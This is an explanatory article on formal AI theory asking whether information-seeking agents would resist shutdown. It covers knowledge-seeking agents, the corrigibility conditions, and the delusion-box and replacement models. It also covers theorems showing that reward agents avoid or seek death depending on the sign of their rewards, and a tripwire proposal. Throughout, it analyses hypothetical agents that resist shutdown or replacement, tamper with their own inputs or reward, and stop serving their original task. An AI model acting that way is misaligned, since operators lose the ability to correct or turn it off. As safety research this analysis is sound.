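# Would an agent that seeks only information resist being shut down?

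## Knowledge-seeking agents and the argument that they resist shutdown

A knowledge-seeking agent is an idealised learner whose only goal is to gain information about its environment. The idea comes from the theory of universal artificial intelligence, which studies what a learner with unlimited computing power could achieve in an initially unknown world. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) developed the model as an alternative to agents that pursue rewards. A machine that has stopped running learns nothing more, so an agent that values only learning appears to have a reason to keep its operators from turning it off. This argument is plausible, but it depends on how the agent represents its own future, and formal models differ on this.

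### Actions, percepts and beliefs

In the standard model, the agent chooses an action at each step, and the environment then returns a percept, which consists of an observation and sometimes a numerical reward. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible history. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines its knowledge-seeking agents in this model.

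The agent does not know which environment it faces, so it assigns a probability to each of several hypotheses. Suppose it can pull a lever wired to a lamp. Under hypothesis A the lamp lights at every pull, and under hypothesis B it lights on half of the pulls, at random. The agent starts with a probability of 1/2 on each hypothesis, which is its prior. To forecast the next pull, it averages the two hypotheses' predictions, weighted by the prior, and gets a probability of 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4 that the lamp lights. This weighted average is called the mixture and written ξ.

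If the lamp lights, Bayes' rule raises the probability of A to (1/2 × 1) / (3/4) = 2/3 and lowers that of B to 1/3. If the lamp stays dark, the agent can discard A. The updated probabilities are called the posterior. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) state the rule for any number of hypotheses in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The posterior weight of a hypothesis is its prior weight times the probability it gave to the percepts so far, divided by the probability the mixture gave to them.

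A reward agent uses these beliefs to choose the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the idealised case. Its hypotheses include every computable environment, and its prior gives each one the weight 2<sup>−K</sup>, where K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments get more weight. No real computer can run AIXI, but it is useful in theory because results about it depend on the agent's goal and beliefs rather than on how a particular agent is engineered.

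### Why Orseau proposed knowledge seekers

Orseau objected that AIXI is not fully autonomous because it depends heavily on rewards that some "teacher" has to define. According to Leike and Hutter, AIXI can also settle into poor behaviour because it explores too little to get rid of the bias in its prior. Every reward agent has to trade off looking for better sources of reward against using the ones it already knows.

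A knowledge seeker does not face the dilemma, because exploration is its whole aim. Orseau explained this in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches the safety of advanced AI. As a second advantage, he said that a knowledge seeker cannot cheat in the way a reward seeker can. A reward seeker that gains control of its reward signal can set the signal to its maximum and stop doing anything useful, but a knowledge seeker learns nothing from inputs it writes itself, because it already knows what they contain. Orseau suspected that knowledge seeking might be the only non-trivial goal with this property, though he said he was not certain.

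Reward-seeking agents can also make use of knowledge seeking. Leike and Hutter describe BayesExp, a design by Tor Lattimore that mostly pursues rewards but switches to an information-seeking policy whenever the available information exceeds a threshold. According to *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), the implementations of the knowledge seekers differ from that of the Bayesian reward agent only in their utility functions.

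### Measuring what an agent learns

The information-seeking agent, which is the main character in the argument about shutdown, maximises expected information gain. For a single action *a*, this quantity is the expected change from prior to posterior, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another):

$$\mathrm{IG}(a)=\sum_{e}\xi(e\mid a)\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid a,e)\,\log_2\frac{w(\nu\mid a,e)}{w(\nu)}$$

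Here *e* ranges over the possible percepts and ν over the hypotheses, while w(ν) is the prior weight of a hypothesis and w(ν | a, e) its posterior weight. Bayes' rule turns the formula into one that is easier to calculate:

$$\mathrm{IG}(a)=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid a)\,\log_2\frac{\nu(e\mid a)}{\xi(e\mid a)}$$

The information gain is large when the hypotheses' predictions differ sharply from their average, because the agent can then use the percept to tell the hypotheses apart.

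Suppose the environment contains a hidden bit, the agent assigns probability 1/2 to each of its values, 0 and 1, and the action "look" reveals it. Each hypothesis predicts its own percept with probability 1, and the mixture predicts that percept with probability 1/2. Each hypothesis therefore contributes 1/2 × log₂(1 / (1/2)) = 1/2 bit to the expected gain, for a total of 1 bit. A second look yields nothing, because only one hypothesis remains, its forecast equals the mixture's, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. One pull of the lever from the earlier example has a smaller expected gain, about 0.31 bits, because a lit lamp is compatible with both hypotheses.

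An agent can gain information in this sense while becoming less certain. Suppose it is 90% sure of a hypothesis, then sees something surprising and falls back to 50%. The divergence between its new and old beliefs is about 0.74 bits, and it counts as having learned that much. The divergence is never negative, whatever the percept, so the expected gain cannot be negative either. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) expresses this expected gain as the mutual information between the agent's future sensor readings and the unknown parameters of its environment, which is also never negative.

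The knowledge-seeking family has two other members. The entropy-seeking agent maximises the Shannon entropy of its percepts (their average unpredictability). The square agent, Orseau's original design, minimises the prior probability of the history it observes. Both designs reward surprise itself, which differs from information about the world when the world is noisy.

### How an interaction can end

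The cycle of action and percept has no built-in end, so a theory of shutdown needs a way to represent one. Universal agents such as AIXI have one largely as a side effect of how their hypotheses are defined. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that produce percepts, and some programs produce a few and then no more. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that no algorithm can determine which programs will do this, so the agent has to keep all of them among its hypotheses. The resulting forecasts are semimeasures, which are probability assignments that may add up to less than one.

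A hypothesis might give the lit lamp a probability of 0.6 and the dark lamp 0.3, leaving 0.1 that belongs to no percept. Martin and colleagues interpret this missing probability as the agent's estimate of the chance that it dies at that step. They reason that a policy only maps histories to actions, so if the next percept never arrives, the agent has nothing to respond to and the cycle stops. They also describe a second model, in which the environment sends a special death percept and repeats it forever, and they prove that the two models are equivalent for a reward agent as long as the death percept carries a reward of zero.

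*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the interpretation of missing probability as a chance of death to policies, so that an agent can also "die" by failing to produce an action. Wyeth and Hutter find it equally natural to treat the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next, and they know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of death. Their doubt bears directly on shutdown, because missing probability arises from how universal agents list their hypotheses and need not match the chance that an operator will use an off switch.

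### Self-preservation and corrigibility

The suspicion that capable machines would resist shutdown is older than the formal work on death. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced systems would try to prevent others from harming them. Even a system that did not value its own existence would do this, because nearly any goal goes better if the system is still there to pursue it. Omohundro used "drive" for a tendency that will be present unless the designers explicitly counteract it, so his claim allows for exceptions.

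In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) applied the point to off switches and named the property that designers would want instead. A corrigible agent meets at least four conditions. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least reports the fault. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds new systems.

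Indifference to shutdown is a much weaker property, but an agent with a positive incentive to stay on lacks even that. An indifferent agent values shutdown and continued operation equally, so it gains nothing by preventing or causing either. Soares and colleagues studied a utility function that produces this indifference by compensating the agent for whatever it would lose when someone presses the shutdown button. They proved that such an agent will not give up any utility, however little, to preserve its shutdown behaviour. For example, if it is writing software for heavy machinery and it would be slightly more convenient to leave out the code that halts the machines when someone presses the button, it will leave that code out. Indifference therefore removes a motive to resist shutdown without giving the agent a reason to cooperate.

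### The argument and its premises

The case that an information-seeking agent has such an incentive runs as follows.

1. Expected information gain is never negative, and the expected gains of successive steps add up. Further percepts can only raise the total or leave it unchanged.
2. Shutdown ends the flow of percepts, so the gain from that moment on is zero.
3. If some available course of action would still help to separate hypotheses that the agent has not ruled out, continuing has an expected gain above zero.
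4. The agent therefore prefers to continue. If it can prevent its shutdown at a smaller cost in information than the shutdown would impose, it will do so.

In the hidden-bit example, the agent misses 1 bit of information if it is shut down before it looks, but nothing if it is shut down afterwards. How strong its incentive to resist shutdown is depends on how much it still has to learn.

Only the argument's first step is a theorem of information theory. The rest is informal until somebody specifies what shutdown is in the model. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau et al.) provides the closest published support, showing that the information-seeking agent avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps. In the MIRI interview, Orseau described a trap as a place where every observation is the same whatever the agent does, which closely resembles an endlessly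 repeated death percept. He contrasted his agent, which sees no value in jumping into the trap, with one that merely wants to predict its future well. The second agent might jump in, because an unchanging future is the easiest to predict.

The argument also looks stronger for knowledge seekers than for reward agents. A reward agent's future can have negative value, and Martin and colleagues prove that a reward agent with negative rewards and full knowledge of its environment will seek death. Information gain is never negative, so if shutdown is worth zero, an information seeker would never prefer it to continuing. If the agent had nothing left to learn, it would be indifferent between the two.

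All of this rests on five premises, and each of them can fail.

- **The agent can represent its own end.** In the standard model the process that chooses actions lies outside the environment, where nothing can touch it. Orseau pointed out that such an agent can still foresee an anvil destroying its sensors and effectors, after which it would receive no information. It is less clear that it can foresee a change to the program that does the foreseeing.
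- **The agent believes that the end can happen.** An agent that gives shutdown a probability of zero has no reason to guard against it. Leike and Hutter rescale the mixture in their definitions of knowledge seekers so that its probabilities add up to one, and a rescaled mixture has no missing probability left to stand for death.
- **The end scores zero.** Wyeth and Hutter note that anyone who reads missing probability as death must assign a utility to histories that break off. Zero further gain is the natural choice for an information seeker, but it is a choice, and a different score would change what the agent prefers.
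- **Only the agent's own learning counts.** An agent whose goal was for its operators or its successor to learn could hand over its records and lose little by stopping. The standard definitions refer to one posterior, the agent's own.
- **The shutdown falls within the planning horizon.** Leike and Hutter give their agents a finite lifetime and count only the information that arrives up to its last step. A shutdown after that step costs the agent nothing, and it would not give up a single bit to prevent it.

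## Agents whose code can be overwritten

In the standard model, the environment cannot change an agent's program, so the agent cannot easily represent its own end. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau placed the program inside the environment, which can then overwrite it, and considered how several idealised agents would respond. They argued that a reward agent and a knowledge seeker would both try to preserve their code. Under certain conditions, the reward agent would care about nothing else, while the knowledge seeker would also need to keep learning. They gave proofs where they could, but supported most of these results only with arguments.

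### Death as replacement

The idea comes from a companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011), in which Orseau and Ring let the environment read the agent's code but not change it, and asked whether agents would modify themselves to their own detriment. Their test case was the Simpleton Gambit, which LessWrong's entry describes as an offer of a larger reward than the agent could get any other way, on the condition that it makes itself unable to do more than repeat a default action. An agent that maximises utility accepts. If it has misjudged the offer, it ends up with very little, because it can no longer act to fix the mistake.

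Ring and Orseau call an agent "mortal" if its code can change so that it no longer pursues its goal. In their second paper, this danger comes from the environment, which can write the agent's code as well as read it. The code is stored in the environment but runs on an infinitely fast computer outside it. At each step the code outputs an action, which includes a proposed next version of the code. The environment then returns a percept and the code that will run next, which may differ from the version the agent proposed.

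The simplest harmful replacement is the "simpleton", a program that takes the same action at every step and always proposes itself as its successor. In this model, the agent dies when such a program replaces it. Percepts keep arriving afterwards, unlike in models where death ends them.

An agent can take this danger into account when it plans. Write *h* for the history, *a* for an action, *e* for the percept that follows and *c* for the code that comes with it. The value of the action is

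$$v(h,a)=\sum_{e}\rho(e\mid ha)\,\bigl[\,w\,u(h')+v(h',c(h'))\,\bigr]$$

where *h′* is the history extended by *a* and *e*, ρ is the agent's forecast, *u* is its utility function and *w* is the weight it gives to that time step. The last term contains *c(h′)*, the action that the newly installed code would choose. The agent therefore predicts what its replacement would do and judges the results by its own current goal. If a simpleton would waste all future opportunities for reward or knowledge, actions that let the simpleton take over have a low value.

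In this model, the agent can thus foresee its replacement as well as any other event. However, the outside computer never stops, so the model has no direct counterpart to a power cut. The closest equivalent is a simpleton that receives the same input forever. In *Space Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) instead had the environment perform all of the agent's computations, so the environment could in principle stop performing them.

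### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau combined the threat of replacement with a second departure from the standard model, in which the agent can tamper with its own inputs. An agent in the real world has a lot of control over its immediate surroundings, so it may discover how to do this. The delusion box represents any mechanism that allows it. The box sits between the agent and the rest of the world, which they call the inner environment. Along with each ordinary action, the agent sends the box a short program. The inner environment produces a percept, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. At first the program passes every percept through unchanged, but the agent can make it substitute any percept the agent chooses.

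A reward agent will use the box to give itself the maximum reward, which is 1 in this model. Let *P* be the probability that the agent assigns to the existence of the box, and let *r̄* be the average reward it expects in a world with a box if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least *P*. Leaving it alone is worth at most *P* × *r̄* + (1 − *P*), even if every world without a box pays the maximum. Using the box is therefore the better choice once

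$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

With an honest average of 0.5, the agent switches to the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. This argument makes the substantial assumption that the agent has explored enough to become that confident, and AIXI may explore too little.

Ring and Orseau reach the same conclusion about two other designs. A goal-seeking agent, which gets its utility from reaching a fixed goal, can set the box to display the observations that count as success. A prediction-seeking agent, which gets its utility from forecasting its inputs correctly, can set the box to produce a sequence that is trivial to forecast. Hibbard (2011) pointed out in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the arguments about these two agents and the reward agent look formal but are not complete proofs.

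The knowledge seeker in the paper is the square agent. Its utility is −ρ(*h*), the negative of the prior probability of its history, and it counts only the utility at a fixed distance in the future. The minus sign becomes important in other models of death. In Ring and Orseau's model, each possible environment is a deterministic program, and ρ(*h*) is the total prior weight of the programs consistent with the history. An observation that rules out some of these programs makes ρ(*h*) smaller.

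Faked inputs cannot keep lowering ρ(*h*) for long. Suppose there are eight equally likely inner environments and the agent already knows that it has a delusion box. If it uses the box to show itself only zeros, all eight environments predict those zeros, and ρ(*h*) is still 1 after a thousand steps. If it instead makes three real observations that each rule out half of the remaining environments, ρ(*h*) falls to 1/8. In general, self-written inputs can teach the agent at most that its world has a delusion box. To learn which of those worlds it is in, it needs real percepts.

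Ring and Orseau conclude that the optimal knowledge seeker "will not consistently use the delusion box", which does not rule out occasional use. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds the conditions that the box cannot generate all observations at random with equal probability and that the agent cannot predict the environment. The first condition is necessary because the square agent counts noise as knowledge. In his interview with MIRI, Orseau acknowledged that the 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television forever, and that one could well regard this as self-delusion.

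Ring and Orseau use "optimal" to describe agents that already know the true environment. An optimal knowledge seeker still has something to seek, because it uses this knowledge only to predict the results of its actions and scores the resulting history by the prior of a learner that started out ignorant. It is like a tutor who knows all the answers and can choose the experiments that would teach a beginner most. Ring and Orseau expect real learners to eventually behave like the optimal agents, but they do not prove it.

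### How a reward agent becomes a survival agent

For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, which receives a utility of 1 at every step at which its original code is still in place, and 0 otherwise. Exploration is somewhat useful to this agent because knowing the environment helps it avoid danger, but only to the extent that it expects exploring to be safe.

This caution can become permanent. Ring and Orseau imagine an environment with two actions, one harmless and one that deletes the agent's program for one step before the environment restores it. Once the survival agent considers such an environment likely enough, it will never try the deleting action again, so it will not find out if that action later becomes harmless.

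Their most striking claim, Statement 6 in the paper, is that a reward agent with a delusion box can turn into this kind of agent. It rests on two conditions. First, the only programs that can ever run are the reward agent itself and a simpleton that makes the box output a reward of 0. Second, the percept has room for both the faked reward and the true information from the inner environment, so the agent can deceive itself about its reward and still observe that environment. The argument has four steps.

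1. The reward agent and the survival agent look equally far ahead and give every step the same weight. If their utilities agree at each step, their optimal behaviour is the same.
2. As long as the optimal reward agent's code is in place, it sets the box to deliver a reward of 1. Any lower setting would fall short of the optimum.
3. If the simpleton has replaced it, the reward is 0.
4. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original code is in place, which is how the survival agent's utility is defined.

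The reward agent's expected total reward is therefore the number of steps it expects its code to remain in place. The original task no longer affects its decisions. It still receives true information about the world, which it can use to watch for threats.

The other two box users are worse off because they have to replace their real percepts to get the full benefit of the box. The goal seeker may need to find a safe state before using the box, which Ring and Orseau suggest it could do by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The prediction seeker faces what they call a "cruel dilemma": it needs information about the world to live longer, but gathering it leads to prediction errors.

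### Why survival does not satisfy a knowledge seeker

A delusion box cannot give a knowledge seeker unlimited utility, but the agent still loses if its code is replaced with a simpleton's, because a simpleton does not choose informative actions. The agent has to keep its code intact to keep choosing them. Ring and Orseau expect the threat of death to make it "somewhat more timorous".

They nevertheless claim, in Statement 7, that the optimal knowledge seeker "cannot be reduced to a survival agent". To explain why, they turn to a simpler relative, the surprise-seeking agent, which receives a utility of 1 whenever its input differs from its prediction. For this agent to be equivalent to a survival agent, surprise and intact code would have to go together at every step. One half of the equivalence holds. If a modified agent receives only a predictable input of 0, as they assume, then a surprise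 shows that the code is intact. The other half fails, because an agent with intact code can still see exactly what it predicted. (The implication arrows printed in the paper point the other way round, but the explanation in words is clear.)

The difference is easiest to see with the utilities side by side. The reward agent here has set its delusion box to 1.

| Situation at one step | Survival agent | Reward agent with the box | Surprise seeker |
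|---|---|---|---|
| Original code, input differs from the prediction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Original code, input matches the prediction | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Simpleton in control | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agents differ in the second row. A sealed room where nobody can reach the code and nothing new ever happens would be ideal for the reward agent but no better than replacement for the surprise seeker.

Ring and Orseau give no numbers, but their definitions are enough to work out a small example. Suppose each agent has four steps left. After the first step, an intruder will install the simpleton with probability *p*, unless the agent has used that step to lock the cabinet holding its code. The reward agent can lock the cabinet while the box keeps giving it reward, so it expects 4 units of reward if it locks the cabinet and 4 − 3*p* if it does not. It will therefore lock the cabinet however small *p* is, as long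 as *p* is above zero.

The surprise seeker loses a step of exploring if it locks the cabinet. Suppose it meets one surprise at each step it explores and none while it locks. It then expects 3 surprises if it locks first and 4 − 3*p* if it explores straight away, so it locks only when *p* is greater than 1/3. Both agents protect themselves against a serious threat, but the surprise seeker, unlike the reward agent, accepts some risk so that it can explore straight away.

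The inference from the surprise seeker to the knowledge seeker is informal. The surprise seeker collects utility at every step, whereas the square agent scores its history once, at a distant moment. The claim is also about what the agents value, and agents with different values may still behave the same way. If the knowledge seeker must either guard its code or lose everything it could still learn, it will guard its code, as a survival agent would.

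The restriction to two programs also matters, and more than Ring and Orseau acknowledge when they write that their result about reward agents "bears a more general meaning". A third program could keep the box at 1 and be no easier to overwrite than the original. The survival agent would resist being overwritten with it, because that agent's utility depends on the original code. The reward agent would lose nothing, because it protects its code only if a replacement would interrupt its stream of reward.

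The knowledge seeker's utility depends on the whole history, including percepts that arrive after its code is replaced. It would therefore lose nothing if the new program explored just as well, and it would have a reason to welcome one that explored better. An operator should expect resistance only when the agent believes the new program would learn less, as an idle program would.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best suited to implement artificial general intelligence. They mean that it does what its designers built it to do even when it could cheat. But by their own account it would also try to survive, so it may not let those designers replace it.

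### Later theorems on self-modification

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) support part of this reasoning with theorems about agents that can change their own policy or utility function. The theorems apply to any utility function with values between 0 and 1. One example in the paper is knowledge seeking, with the utility adjusted to 1 − ρ(*h*) to fit this range. An agent's behavior depends on how it evaluates a future in which its policy or utility function has changed.

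An "ignorant" agent uses its current utility function and assumes that it will keep following its current policy. Self-modification therefore doesn't change the value it calculates, so it may damage itself by accident. An ignorant knowledge seeker would see no reason to protect its code, however much it had left to learn, because it would not account for the learning it would lose if the code were overwritten.

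A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have then, so its optimal choice is to install a utility function that always returns 1. This is a theorem that holds for any original goal, so it applies to knowledge seekers too. A hedonistic knowledge seeker may be unable to fake knowledge through its inputs, but it can replace the standard by which it measures knowledge. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent that has done this might care only about its survival, or might not care whether it is shut down. They leave open which conditions lead to which outcome.

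A "realistic" agent uses its current utility function and takes into account that its future policy may be different. Ring and Orseau's formula for modifiable agents describes such an agent. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy only makes changes that keep its behaviour optimal by its original goal. Their theorem covers every optimal policy, while Hibbard had earlier shown that some optimal policy avoids self-modification.

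This result supports the idea that a knowledge seeker would not turn itself into a simpleton unless it lost no knowledge by doing so. It gives less direct support to the idea that the agent would resist an operator. Everitt and colleagues say that a realistic agent will resist designers who want to correct a badly specified utility function, but they infer this from the theory. The theorem doesn't cover it, because their model includes only changes that the agent itself makes.

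All of these results also assume that the agent knows, or has learned, which actions would change its code. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments, describes the case where actions in the environment modify the agent in initially unknown ways as "mostly left untouched". This case is harder for a knowledge seeker than for an agent that can stay with familiar actions, because the knowledge seeker has to try unfamiliar actions to learn anything, and one of them may install the simpleton.

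## Reward agents that avoid or seek death

Martin and colleagues modeled death as the end of all percepts, as when someone switches a machine off. In Ring and Orseau's model, by contrast, percepts keep arriving after a simpleton has replaced the agent. Martin and colleagues proved that a reward agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative, and seeks it if they are always negative. A designer can therefore make an agent that avoids death seek it instead by subtracting a large enough constant from every reward. Making the agent indifferent is harder, because the constant that works in one situation fails in another.

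### A percept that never arrives

Martin and colleagues define the probability of death at a given step as the missing probability at that step. If μ is the true environment, *h* the history and *a* the agent's action, it is

$$L_\mu(h,a)=1-\sum_{e}\mu(e\mid h,a)$$

where the sum runs over all percepts *e* that could come next. The definition is very general because the missing probability can be different after every history and every action. It can describe an off switch that works half of the time, or a battery that is certain to fail at the thousandth step. It also ignores the cause of death, so a reward agent treats an operator's decision to shut it down like any other accident with the same probability.

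In their second model, death is a permanent state in which the agent receives the same death percept forever. The reward in this percept determines how good or bad it is to die. The observation doesn't matter, because the agent can no longer use it.

An environment could have both a death state and missing probability, which would seem to give the agent two ways to die. Martin and colleagues remove this complication by translating missing probability into a death state. They construct a second environment, μ′, from any environment μ as follows.

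1. Every ordinary percept keeps the probability it has in μ.
2. The death percept receives the missing probability and carries a reward of 0.
3. Once the death percept has appeared, it appears at every later step with probability 1.

The probabilities in μ′ add up to one. If the lamp from the earlier example lights with probability 0.6 and stays dark with probability 0.3, the death percept has the remaining probability of 0.1.

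Martin and colleagues prove that every policy has the same value in μ′ as in μ, whatever the history (Theorem 5). They split the expected sum of rewards in μ′ into two parts. Rewards that arrive with ordinary percepts have the same size and probability in both environments, and rewards that arrive with the death percept are all 0. The totals are therefore equal, so a reward agent behaves the same way in both environments.

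An agent that models its world with semimeasures therefore acts as if it would receive a reward of 0 forever after death, even though nobody specified that value. Martin and colleagues point out that such an agent can reason effectively about death without representing it explicitly, let alone in a form its designers would recognise. The proof assumes that the agent's utility is a sum of rewards, so it does not automatically extend to knowledge seekers.

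### Certain death under positive and negative rewards

The next results concern an agent that knows the true environment. This removes the question of what the agent believes about death, which matters a great deal for AIXI because it has to learn the risk from a history that it has survived. If the agent takes action *a* at step *t*, the value of that action is

$$V(h,a)=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{e}\mu(e\mid h,a)\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,r+\Gamma_{t+1}V(h')\bigr]$$

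Here *r* is the reward contained in the percept *e*, and *h′* is the history extended by *a* and *e*. The discount γ<sub>t</sub> is the weight of step *t*, and Γ<sub>t</sub> is the total weight of that step and all later ones. (Martin and colleagues print Γ<sub>t</sub> as the sum of the weights up to step *t*. This looks like a slip, because the definition they cite from Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) sums the weights from step *t* onwards.) Dividing by Γ<sub>t</sub> turns the value into a weighted average per step, so a reward of 0.6 at every future step gives a value of 0.6.

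Lemma 6 shows that an action that makes death certain has value 0. If the missing probability after the action is 1, every percept has probability 0, so every term in the sum is multiplied by 0.

Theorem 7 covers rewards that are bounded and never negative. Martin and colleagues assume that at least one available action has a nonzero value, since otherwise the agent has no interesting decision to make. Because rewards are never negative, that value must be positive. An action that leads to certain immediate death has a value of 0, so the agent will not take it.

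Theorem 8 covers rewards that are bounded and always negative. Any action that does not lead to certain death has some chance of producing another percept, which brings a negative reward that no later reward can make up for. Such an action is therefore worth less than 0. Certain death is worth 0, so the agent will take an action that leads to it if one is available.

Martin and colleagues introduce Theorem 8 as a result about "non-positive" rewards, but the proof requires strictly negative ones. If the agent could receive a reward of 0 forever, that future would be worth as much as death, and the agent could choose either. This affects their main example, in which they shift rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0. An agent that got the maximum reward of 1 at every step before the shift gets 0 at every step after it, and has no reason to seek death.

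Both theorems cover only certain, immediate death. An agent with positive rewards may still accept a risk of death, or a certain death later, if it receives enough reward in the meantime. Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment has such a risk. At each step the agent can take a safe action with a reward of 1 or a risky action with a reward of 2. The risky action has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

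An agent that always takes the safe action gets 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always takes the risky action collects its reward at step *t* only if it has survived *t* tosses of a fair coin, so it gets 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3. The safe policy is better here, but if the risky reward were more than 3, the agent would always take the risk, even though it would then have a 3/4 chance of dying within two steps. Positive rewards therefore give the agent a reason to stay alive, but other rewards can outweigh it.

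### Why a constant makes a difference

Martin and colleagues call it surprising that the range of the rewards matters. In the usual theory, adding a constant to every reward or multiplying every reward by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best. Leike and Hutter state this rule on the condition that the environment is a proper probability measure, with no missing probability.

The condition is necessary because an agent collects rewards only while it is alive. Suppose a designer subtracts a constant *c* from every reward. For a given policy, let *T* be the expected share of the remaining time that the agent will be alive, with each step weighted by its discount. The policy's value changes to

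$$V_{\text{shifted}}=V-c\,T$$

If the agent cannot die, *T* is 1 for every policy, so all policies lose the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. Policies that lead to an earlier death than others have a smaller *T* and lose less. Multiplying by a positive number is still harmless, because it leaves the value of death at 0.

The lamp example shows the same thing. Suppose a lit lamp gives a reward of 1 and a dark one gives 0, so one pull has an expected reward of 0.6. If the designer subtracts 1 from each reward, a lit lamp gives 0, a dark one gives −1, and the expected reward is −0.3. It falls by only 0.9 because with probability 0.1 no percept arrives, so there is no reward to reduce. If the designer also adds an explicit death percept and lowers its reward from 0 to −1, the expected reward falls by the full 1, to −0.4. An agent with this kind of death percept would keep its original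 preferences however much the designer shifted all the rewards.

A shift can change an agent's attitude to risk well before any reward becomes negative. The table shows the effect of several shifts in the perilous environment, with an added third action that always causes death. Wyeth and Hutter give the values for unshifted rewards, and the rest follow from the same sums.

| Change to every reward | Always safe | Always risky | Certain death | Preferred |
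|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Safe |
| None | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | Safe |
| Subtract 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Safe or risky |
| Subtract 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | Risky |
| Subtract 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | Risky or death |
| Subtract 3 | −2 | −0.33 | 0 | Death |

Subtracting 0.6 from both rewards would leave them positive, at 0.4 and 1.4, but the agent would already prefer to gamble with its life at every step. Theorem 7 would still hold, because the agent would still reject certain death. A test that offered the agent only an action certain to kill it would therefore not reveal the change.

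None of this is specific to universal agents. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) recommends subtracting the average reward to speed up learning in tasks that never end, but warns against doing so in tasks divided into episodes. In its example, an agent on a grid receives −1 at each step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy is to get there as fast as possible. Subtracting the average makes every reward 0, so all policies become equally good, including those that never reach the goal. Reaching the goal ends the rewards, as death does in the theorems.

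Researchers have also found this problem in trained systems. In adversarial imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert, and a second program rewards it according to how closely it resembles the expert. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes a "survival bias" under positive reward functions and a "termination bias" under negative ones, both of which can hinder learning. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) proposes a remedy that resembles the explicit death percept. The learner's inputs mark the state after an episode ends, and the second program learns a reward for that state based on whether the expert would want to reach it. The value of ending then comes from the expert's behaviour instead of being fixed at 0.

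### Can a shift make an agent indifferent?

An agent avoids death if its rewards are too high and seeks death if they are too low. It is indifferent at some point in between, and that point depends on its prospects.

Suppose that after some history, continuing is worth 0.6 per step, death is worth 0, and the agent will not die unless it chooses to. The agent then avoids death. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, continuing is worth −0.4 and the agent seeks death. If the designer subtracts 0.6, continuing is worth 0, the same as death, and the agent gains nothing by preventing or causing its shutdown.

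Subtracting a constant 0.6 makes the agent indifferent to shutdown only when continuing was originally worth exactly 0.6. When its work is going better than usual and continuing was originally worth 0.7, the subtraction leaves 0.1, so the agent resists shutdown. When its work is going worse than usual and continuing was originally worth 0.5, the subtraction leaves −0.1, so the agent seeks death. An adjustment that varied with the history could match the agent's prospects as they changed.

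An agent whose prospects equal the constant on average may still resist being shut down if it can end itself later. Suppose the next step gives a reward of 0.6 and also reveals whether each later step will give 0.7 or 0.5, with equal probability. Subtracting the constant, 0.6, leaves each later step worth either 0.1 or −0.1. If the agent can't end itself later, these average out to 0 and it is indifferent to being shut down now. If it can, it will do so in the bad case and get 0 instead of −0.1. Its later prospects then average 0.05 per step, so it prefers to stay on until it learns which case it is in, and it has a reason to resist an operator who wants to shut it down immediately.

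If continuing carries some risk of death, the constant has to equal the highest average reward per expected step alive that any policy can achieve. In the perilous environment this is 2, the reward of the risky action, although the best policy before the shift was worth only 1. A designer would need to know the environment well to find the right constant, and would have to find it again after every history.

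Martin and colleagues prove that reward agents avoid certain death when rewards have one sign and seek it when rewards have the other. They do not claim to have found a way to make agents indifferent to death. They write that the reward range "in a certain sense" sets the strength of a universal agent's drive to preserve itself. The calculations above support this, but they also show that the same reward range has different effects in different situations.

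### An agent designed to end itself

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety measure. They compare it to a tripwire, a safeguard discussed in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. They say existing tripwire proposals require designers to specify a condition that the agent must not violate, and they doubt that any such condition could withstand a sufficiently intelligent agent's efforts to get around it. An agent with negative rewards would not need such a condition, because it would have an incentive to destroy itself once it was competent enough, and would therefore not go on improving itself towards superintelligence.

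Such an agent could still be useful until it found a way to die sooner. As long as nothing it does affects when it dies, *T* is the same for all its policies, so subtracting a constant from its rewards does not change how the policies rank. It would do the same work as it would have done with the original rewards.

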